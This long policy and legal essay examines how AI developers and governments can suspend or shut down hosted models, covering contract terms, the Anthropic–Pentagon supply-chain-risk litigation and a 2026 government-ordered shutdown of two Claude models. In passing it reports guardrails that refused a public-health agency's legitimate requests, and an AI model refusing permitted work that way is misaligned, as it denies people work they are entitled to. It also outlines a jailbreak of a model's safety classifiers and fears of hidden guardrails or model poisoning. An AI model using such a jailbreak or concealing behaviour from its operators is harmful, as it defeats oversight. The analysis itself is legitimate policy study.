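Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer's access for building a competing product, as well as in response to an attack on the service. For any suspension, Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, which need not come in advance, and to restore access once the cause is resolved, if it can be. The suspension clause does not explicitly require an explanation, whereas a party that ends the contract over a material breach must describe the breach.

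Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A customer that suspects a bad motive must normally spend 45 days trying to settle the dispute informally before beginning arbitration, so the contract may be over before an arbitrator hears the case. The customer could ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime, but it would have to argue against a right it had accepted in the contract.

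OpenAI's business agreement comes closer to separating safety from other grounds. Under the May 2025 version, OpenAI may suspend a customer when the law requires it, when the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or when suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". In an emergency, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. OpenAI cannot end the agreement early for convenience, so a customer with a fixed term has more protection than under Anthropic's standard terms.

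But the agreement defines a Security Emergency broadly, as any use of the service that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm, infringement of somebody's rights, or liability to OpenAI. A customer planning a cyberattack would create a Security Emergency, and so might one that infringed a film studio's copyright by generating pictures of its characters. The agreement also bans customers from using OpenAI's output to develop competing models, so breaking that ban is a separate ground for suspension.

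A safety withdrawal need not involve the suspension clause. If OpenAI replaced a faulty model with an older one for its business customers, as it did in ChatGPT, it could rely on its general right to update the service. It would have to notify customers only if the change materially reduced what the service could do, and they would then have five business days to decide whether to leave. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also let it remove customised versions of ChatGPT, which users build and share, at any time, for any reason and without notice.

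Google (2026) offers British government buyers a longer warning in its cloud terms, promising at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement. The promise does not limit changes that Google needs to make to comply with the law, address a material security risk, or avoid a "substantial economic or material technical ...". A buyer could therefore lose the protection because a service had become dangerous or too expensive to run.

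### Could a customer tell the difference?

Suppose a buyer initially thinks that a cut-off is equally likely to be commercial or for safety. It expects 90 per cent of commercial cut-offs to be selective, and 60 per cent of safety ones, since many of those target misuse by particular customers. If it then sees a selective cut-off, the probability that the motive is commercial is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

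The buyer has learned little about the developer's motive. If the developer had withdrawn the model from everyone, the same assumptions would give an 80 per cent probability that the motive was safety. A withdrawal from everyone is therefore stronger evidence of a safety motive than a selective withdrawal is of a commercial one. That probability would be lower if developers often retired models for everyone to save money.

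Customers can look for other clues to a developer's motive. Windsurf could see that competing tools still had direct access and that its own users could still pay Anthropic for the same models. Both facts counted against a safety motive, but they did not rule out a shortage of capacity, since a supplier short of computers has to turn some customers away. Kaplan resolved the question by naming the main reason in public, which a more guarded executive might not have done.

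A customer accused of misconduct at least knows what it did. Unit 8200 knew what it had stored on Azure, and OpenAI knew how its staff had used Claude Code, but neither could tell whether the supplier would have treated a less controversial or less competitive customer the same way. The company with 60 accounts was worse off, because it could not connect the suspension to anything it had done.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to reveal little. Explaining in detail how they detected misuse could help the next offender avoid detection, and their promises of privacy may limit what they know. Microsoft, for example, examined its own business records but not the Israeli ministry's stored data, and Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A newspaper is unlikely to investigate on behalf of a company with 60 accounts, so such a customer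 usually has only the developer's explanation.

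## Does a safety motive reassure the buyer?

A buyer can believe its supplier cares about safety and still object to the supplier's power over the product. The closest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Two courts ruled on it in August and September 2026 and disagreed about whether Anthropic's motives mattered.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

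American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers, including permission for offensive cyber operations. It still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that kill without a person making the decision. At first the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

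That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two.

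Anthropic's reasons were only partly about safety in the usual sense. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. An engineer might raise the same concern about an untested brake. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Much of that argument is about what a government should be free to do, even with software that works perfectly. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

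On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the department needed a model the first threat treated as too risky to use.

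Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

### What the Pentagon said it feared

The government based its case on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it felt the department had crossed the company's red lines. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes a government lawyer who feared that the company "will manipulate the software".

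Michael later pointed to two incidents. In the first, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. In the second, Michael said, Anthropic's leaders offered at a December 2025 meeting to consider exceptions to the two limits if the department called them in real time to ask. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never sought a role in approving operations and had offered a clause disclaiming any veto over them.

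If Michael described the offer correctly, a commander would understandably dislike it, because the person at Anthropic who answered the call might be sincere about safety and still say no, or take twenty minutes to decide.

### Anthropic's technical answer

Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Once it supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what anyone asks it. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, includes a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block requests. The two limits were therefore purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

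A deployed model also stays the same until somebody replaces it. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new version, and the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it before approving it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, compared this to a restaurant cake, because the chef cannot change the recipe once the waiter has served it.

The government never produced evidence against this account, and its own position changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a new version.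 Lawfare describes a related concern about undisclosed guardrails that would enforce the company's own limits.

A hidden guardrail is harder to rule out than a remote switch. The Pentagon can check whether a computer has a connection to Anthropic, but it cannot tell from a model's parameters what the model will do in every situation. Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Suppose a new version of Claude could plan supply convoys well but refused to help once a plan included autonomous weapons. Tests that included such plans would find the refusal, but they might miss it if it appeared only in circumstances nobody had thought to try.

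Guardrails have hindered a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Once Anthropic found out, it worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But the guardrails had still interfered with public-health work, the kind of mistaken activation that buyers of earlier products feared.

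### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, set aside the designation under the first law. Congress passed that law in 2010 to protect military computer systems from foreign spies, terrorists and other hostile groups. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

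Lin read this as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She found that the government had no "articulable basis" to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and many software suppliers could hide something in an update. Anthropic differed only in that the government distrusted it because of its questions, its refusal of the terms and its public criticism.

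She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond before acting. Lin thought what the government did next was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would poison its software. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

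Lin wrote in the ruling that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's control can switch to another, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. Lin objected to the government treating a difficult supplier as an enemy and trying to drive away that supplier's other customers.

### The Washington ruling

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three of the court's judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain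 Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Does the law require hostility? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
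| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the verbs in the 2018 law their plain dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the definitions, under which to "manipulate" is to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow. Neither word requires a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

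The majority also answered the point that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model. The Pentagon cannot go on using models "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions of Claude, which only Anthropic can make. The Pentagon would depend on Anthropic for them much as F-35 operators depend on American parts.

Katsas and Rao deferred more to the Pentagon on national security than Lin had, and found "ample support" for its conclusion. They also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that they attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. Hegseth's January order partly supports their view, since it applied to every AI supplier, but it does not explain why he went beyond ending the contract.

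Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" and at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon found unreasonable would count as certain to manipulate its own product. She had already called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

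Outside lawyers have mostly criticised the majority. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains that the ruling does not distinguish open licensing terms from hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's words describe different threats from those the judges found using a dictionary. Henderson's reading fits the neighbouring words well, because "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both imply ill will. But the definition also includes "extract data", which does not. And in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the earlier law had said "an adversary", which suggests it wanted to cover more people.

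On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either as the same three judges or as the full court. It argued that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order temporarily blocking its measures, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

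### Why control can matter whatever the motive

Whether or not the majority's reading of the law stands, a buyer has a practical reason to take a similar view. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin paid too little attention to "operational uncertainty". If a supplier can withhold an essential system, change it or attach conditions to it, the military cannot plan on having it, even if the supplier would never commit sabotage.

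A safety motive removes one source of uncertainty, because a supplier that acts only for safety will not cut off a buyer to raise the price or win a political concession. But the supplier and the buyer may disagree about what is safe. Suppose Anthropic could stop Claude, and did so because it sincerely believed that an operation relied on Claude for decisions the model could not make well. The Pentagon might think that the model was good enough and that delay would lead to more deaths, and it would then see the shutdown as interference.

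The invented figures in the earlier model of a buyer's choice show how much agreement a buyer would need. Let a be the share of the supplier's sincere safety shutdowns that the buyer also considers justified. In those cases the buyer gains h − k, the harm averted minus the cost of the outage, which was $6 million. In the others it loses L, which was $50 million. Leaving aside price and quality, the buyer is better off with the supplier's shutdown right if

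a(h − k) > (1 − a)L.

With those figures, the buyer has to agree with the supplier about 89 per cent of the time. If a disputed shutdown costs only $4 million, as a brief outage did in the model, 40 per cent is enough. If it costs $500 million because it happens during a battle, the buyer has to agree almost 99 per cent of the time. An army therefore has little room to disagree with its supplier's shutdown decisions, while a bank that loses its customer-service agent for an afternoon can tolerate frequent disagreement.

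A sincere safety motive can increase the buyer's risk of being cut off. A supplier interested only in money would have little reason to interrupt a paying customer. One with strong convictions might accept a large loss to stop something it considered wrong, and it would be most tempted during the operations that mattered most to both sides. Amodei had shown that Anthropic would give up government business over its two limits, which was good evidence that the company was sincere about them, and therefore also evidence that it might act on them.

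The main objection to this argument is that it would rule out buying new models from any outside supplier, because every maker of large AI models has some control over its next version. The Pentagon went on dealing with other AI companies, and its lawyers conceded that those companies' models were no easier to inspect than Claude. Its worry about Anthropic was "trust". Michael's memorandum cited the company's insistence on its limits, its public statements and its questions about an operation as reasons to expect trouble.

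So the Pentagon did consider the supplier's purpose, contrary to premise 3 of the argument from analogy, but counted it against the supplier. It seems to have preferred companies with the same sort of control over their products and no declared wish to limit how the Pentagon used those products. The majority's distinction between "what" and "why" is an interpretation of a statute, and it does not describe very well how this buyer chose between suppliers.

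A better promise might not have solved the problem. Government lawyers said they feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to match "its moral and policy judgments", whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation simply by accepting all lawful uses. That would mean the government could not believe such a promise, but Michael was still trying to get Anthropic's signature the day after the designation, so he presumably thought the signature was worth something.

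### How far other buyers resemble the Pentagon

Buyers of earlier products often feared a foreign government, but Anthropic is an American company. The Pentagon also had powers over it that no ordinary customer has. It could threaten to compel supply, and in June the government itself ordered a shutdown. The Pentagon may therefore have had less reason to worry about a supplier's control than, say, the German army would. If its objection was sincere, foreign governments have even more reason to object. But few customers want AI for anything as deadly or urgent, and most have less to lose from a disputed shutdown.

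The dispute was also about limits on use, not about stopping a dangerous system. A usage limit restricts what a customer can do with a working product, while a safety shutdown, in the clearest case, stops a product that has gone wrong. Nobody at the Pentagon argued for keeping Claude running if it started to attack American computers. Supplier and buyer would agree almost every time about a failure like that, so a in the inequality would be close to 1. The dispute therefore shows that a safety motive may not reassure a buyer who disagrees with the supplier about safety, but it is weaker evidence about buyers who agree.

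But the two kinds of case can be hard to separate. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Claude might choose the wrong target, which is a claim that the system is dangerous. A contract that let Anthropic stop Claude whenever it was "unsafe" would have led to the same argument, this time over what counted as unsafe.

The charge of retaliation makes the Pentagon's behaviour harder to interpret. If Lin is right, the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and the fear of a cut-off was mostly an excuse it found afterwards. The dispute would then be better evidence of how this administration treats its critics than of how buyers weigh a supplier's control. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the two limits had been in force for about two years without anyone raising a supply-chain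 concern. The appeals court's ruling does not show how other buyers would assess the risk, because the judges deferred to the Pentagon's assessment.

Other customers' reactions do not help much either. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic after the government acted, expressing fear and confusion about what might happen if they stayed. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. These companies had reason to fear the government's power over their contracts, but nothing suggests they feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off.

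The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is more informative. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had declared the model's supplier a risk, but agency officials apparently wanted the model's abilities enough to accept that supplier anyway. Governments that kept their F-35s because they had no substitute behaved similarly.

### Would the ruling cover a pure safety shutdown?

Under a hypothetical contract, the Pentagon could use Claude for any lawful purpose, accessing it through Anthropic's computers. Anthropic could stop the model only if it found Claude breaking into systems that nobody had told it to attack. A developer's right to shut down its model could hardly be more purely about safety.

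The majority's reasoning seems to cover a shutdown made for safety. By stopping the model, Anthropic would control a system and decline to allow its use, which fits the dictionary definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" that the majority used. A good purpose would be no defence, because the definition depends on what Anthropic does. In one respect the government would have a stronger case than it had in September, when Anthropic had contractual limits but no technical means to enforce them. Here Anthropic would have both the right to stop the model and the means to do so.

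A product that falls within the definition is not automatically banned, because the 2018 law permits the Pentagon to exclude a supplier but does not require it to. The Secretary must first determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The purpose of the shutdown right could matter a good deal at that stage. Officials might decide that a way to stop runaway agents makes their systems safer on balance, or ask to control the shutdown themselves. Henderson's account of the majority's rule also refers to restrictions that the department "deems unreasonably restrictive", which would not apply to a safeguard the department wanted.

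But the buyer would make that judgement, and courts would be slow to overrule it. A later Secretary could reach the opposite conclusion about the same clause. A developer that wanted to keep its shutdown right would therefore have to persuade each new set of officials that the right was worth having, and its good intentions would not be enough.

Anthropic's safety right would be secure if the full court adopted Henderson's reading, since a power that both sides have written into a contract is neither hostile nor deceptive. But her reading protects suppliers who are honest about their terms, whatever their motive, so it would also protect a clause that openly let a supplier cut off the Pentagon for refusing a price increase.

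## What did the shutdown of June 2026 show?

The Pentagon had worried that Anthropic might stop Claude against the government's wishes, but on 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to stop two Claude models. Customers around the world lost access to them for almost three weeks.

### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic built Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that wanted to find software flaws before attackers did.

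Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

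The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump personally authorised a restriction. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the United States or abroad.

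Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick when he realised that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. The same official said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency had judged the company's first changes inadequate. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick let more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He withdrew the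 controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working out with the government when Mythos 5's foreign partners could use it again.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Fable 5 had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

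Administration officials thought the jailbreak was far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also said that Amodei had refused to act and had left the government no choice. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. In the same article, an administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, but it says the government explicitly approved the release.

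Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

Most of the public evidence favours Anthropic. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban, arguing that no real risk justified it. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

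But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, not the most that a determined attacker could have got with the same technique. Anthropic itself considered the model underlying Fable 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an official could reasonably worry that a small gap in them would lead to a larger one. That would justify an urgent investigation. It is much less clear that it justified a shutdown, because the eventual remedy was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could probably have blocked a wider range of requests as a stopgap while it trained the classifier. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

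### The letter and the law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. The department did not publish the letter, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Customers could read it only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

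Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. One law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick told Amodei that officials feared Anthropic's models would reach such users, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, including a Canadian accountant or a Japanese hospital. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

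The larger legal doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued opinions that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power to control it.

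The department could answer that distillation lets foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this to the export rules for software. Those rules restrict showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people write and read. They exempt object code, which machines run, even though an engineer can sometimes recover source code from it with a lot of effort. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer an export.

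Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. That would support blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including recipes and sales reports, the government would also have to prove that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

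No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Four members of Congress from both parties had asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether he had judged other models by the same standard and whether the department had followed the required interagency process. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

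One of the signatories was Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. Wanting the government to have a shutdown power is consistent with objecting to this use of it. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process, but that it had not followed such a process here.

### The developer's switch in the government's hands

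Anthropic thought Fable 5 was safe enough to sell and said so in public, but turned it off within five hours of receiving the letter. Even a customer who knew everything about Anthropic's motives could not have predicted the shutdown from them, because a government can force a developer under its authority to use any shutdown mechanism the developer has.

The earlier model of a buyer's choice makes the problem more exact. In that model, e is the yearly chance of an abusive or mistaken shutdown. Let d be the chance that the developer carries out such a shutdown by its own choice, and g the chance that its government orders one. If the two are independent, then

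e = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − g).

With the invented figures used there, the buyer refuses a stoppable system if e is above 1 per cent. Suppose d is 1 per cent and g is 2 per cent, which makes e about 3 per cent. If the developer became perfectly trustworthy, d would fall to zero, but e would still be 2 per cent and the buyer would still refuse. Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI would not help a French bank in this position, because the same government can command both, so the bank should first compare the countries where suppliers are based and then the companies themselves.

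The buyer can instead limit what it loses in a shutdown. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, so many of them had a worse service rather than none. In the earlier calculation, a buyer with a good backup could tolerate a g of up to 5 per cent, so 2 per cent would be acceptable. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, customers would have needed a backup from outside the company.

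The developer's character still affects how a government gets a model withdrawn. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic refused, so they had to use a law that others could then read about, criticise and challenge in court. A more compliant company might have withdrawn the model and blamed a technical fault.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had complied more readily with a government request to cut off one customer's access to Mythos. The customer was a global telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut it off soon after the government asked. News reports suggested that the customer was South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Axios reported that the administration had also threatened export controls, though the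 source said Anthropic acted without the threat. This selective cut-off got much less attention than the June shutdown, but a foreign buyer may have more reason to fear it, because a single customer cut off by private request has few allies and no published order to challenge.

Americans lost Fable 5 too, partly because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. Export law gave Lutnick power over foreign nationals, but Christakis doubts that any law gave the government a clear and immediate way to stop Americans from using the model at home. With nationality checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans while cutting off everyone else. Knowing more about its customers helps a developer exempt hospitals from a shutdown or stop one criminal, but it would also help a government cut off one country.

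### Customers wanted the models back

Security companies lost a tool they had only begun to use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who runs an advisory firm, as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers could make full use of such models. The article also reports that executives from Adobe, Zoom, Google and other companies wrote to Lutnick to complain that he had taken the best models away from defenders.

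*A legal tech startup is suing the US government* (Thubron) reports that Legion told the court every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. That is a strong claim about a product that had been on sale for three days, and a litigant has reason to exaggerate its losses. Still, Legion and the executives complained about the US government, not Anthropic. They wanted the hosted model back, which is different from wanting a model that nobody could switch off.

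Their reaction may not be typical. Many of them were American companies, which could sue their own government or write to its officials and expect to be heard. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, was more cautious and suggested that multinational companies include the loss of AI models in their continuity plans, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

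The shutdown may also discourage people from reporting faults. Amazon told the government about a jailbreak, and the government's response took a product away from Amazon's own engineers, some of whom joked that their company had "snitched". The next customer that finds a jailbreak in a model it depends on may hesitate to tell the government. An unnamed lawyer told Bloomberg Government that developers' voluntary cooperation was also at risk, because they might see little reason to share their models with officials whose tests they thought inaccurate. Anthropic, however, promised the government more access.

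### Allies asked for guarantees

European politicians treated the shutdown as proof of their fears. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a real kill switch over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, warned that others could unplug a dependent nation overnight. The left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of an American digital colony. In Britain, Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said hospitals had been piloting the model.

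In private, allied governments seem to have been more interested in keeping access than in giving it up. At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, leaders reportedly discussed a channel for "trusted partners" (vetted allies and companies) to regain access to the models. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, thinks this is a better guide to European policy than the talk of sovereignty. He expects Europe to keep depending on American AI and to negotiate the terms.

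The European Union tried to negotiate almost at once. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration and asked mainly for a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models. Reiners reports that he did not get even an informal one. Washington had, however, given an informal assurance that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips, after which France dropped its objections to membership.

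The State Department then tried to change how people described the shutdown. In a cable dated 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave American diplomats talking points against the idea of a kill switch, according to ARY News' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The diplomats were to deny that the government had a "magic button" and to argue that pausing narrow uses, or testing a powerful product for 30 days before release, was not a kill switch. The cable did not mention Anthropic.

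Those talking points do not match what happened in June. Fable 5 was already on sale, and the order covered all uses by foreigners, including harmless ones. The denial is accurate only if "kill switch" means a button that officials press themselves. Lutnick sent a letter, and the company obeyed it and shut off the models the same evening.

Kessler's testimony also undercut the cable, because it would make it hard for an ally to conclude that the power did not exist. S&P Global reported on 17 July that he had told a House committee that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. He was explaining why developers would cooperate with a supposedly voluntary testing scheme.

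### Was Washington coercing its allies?

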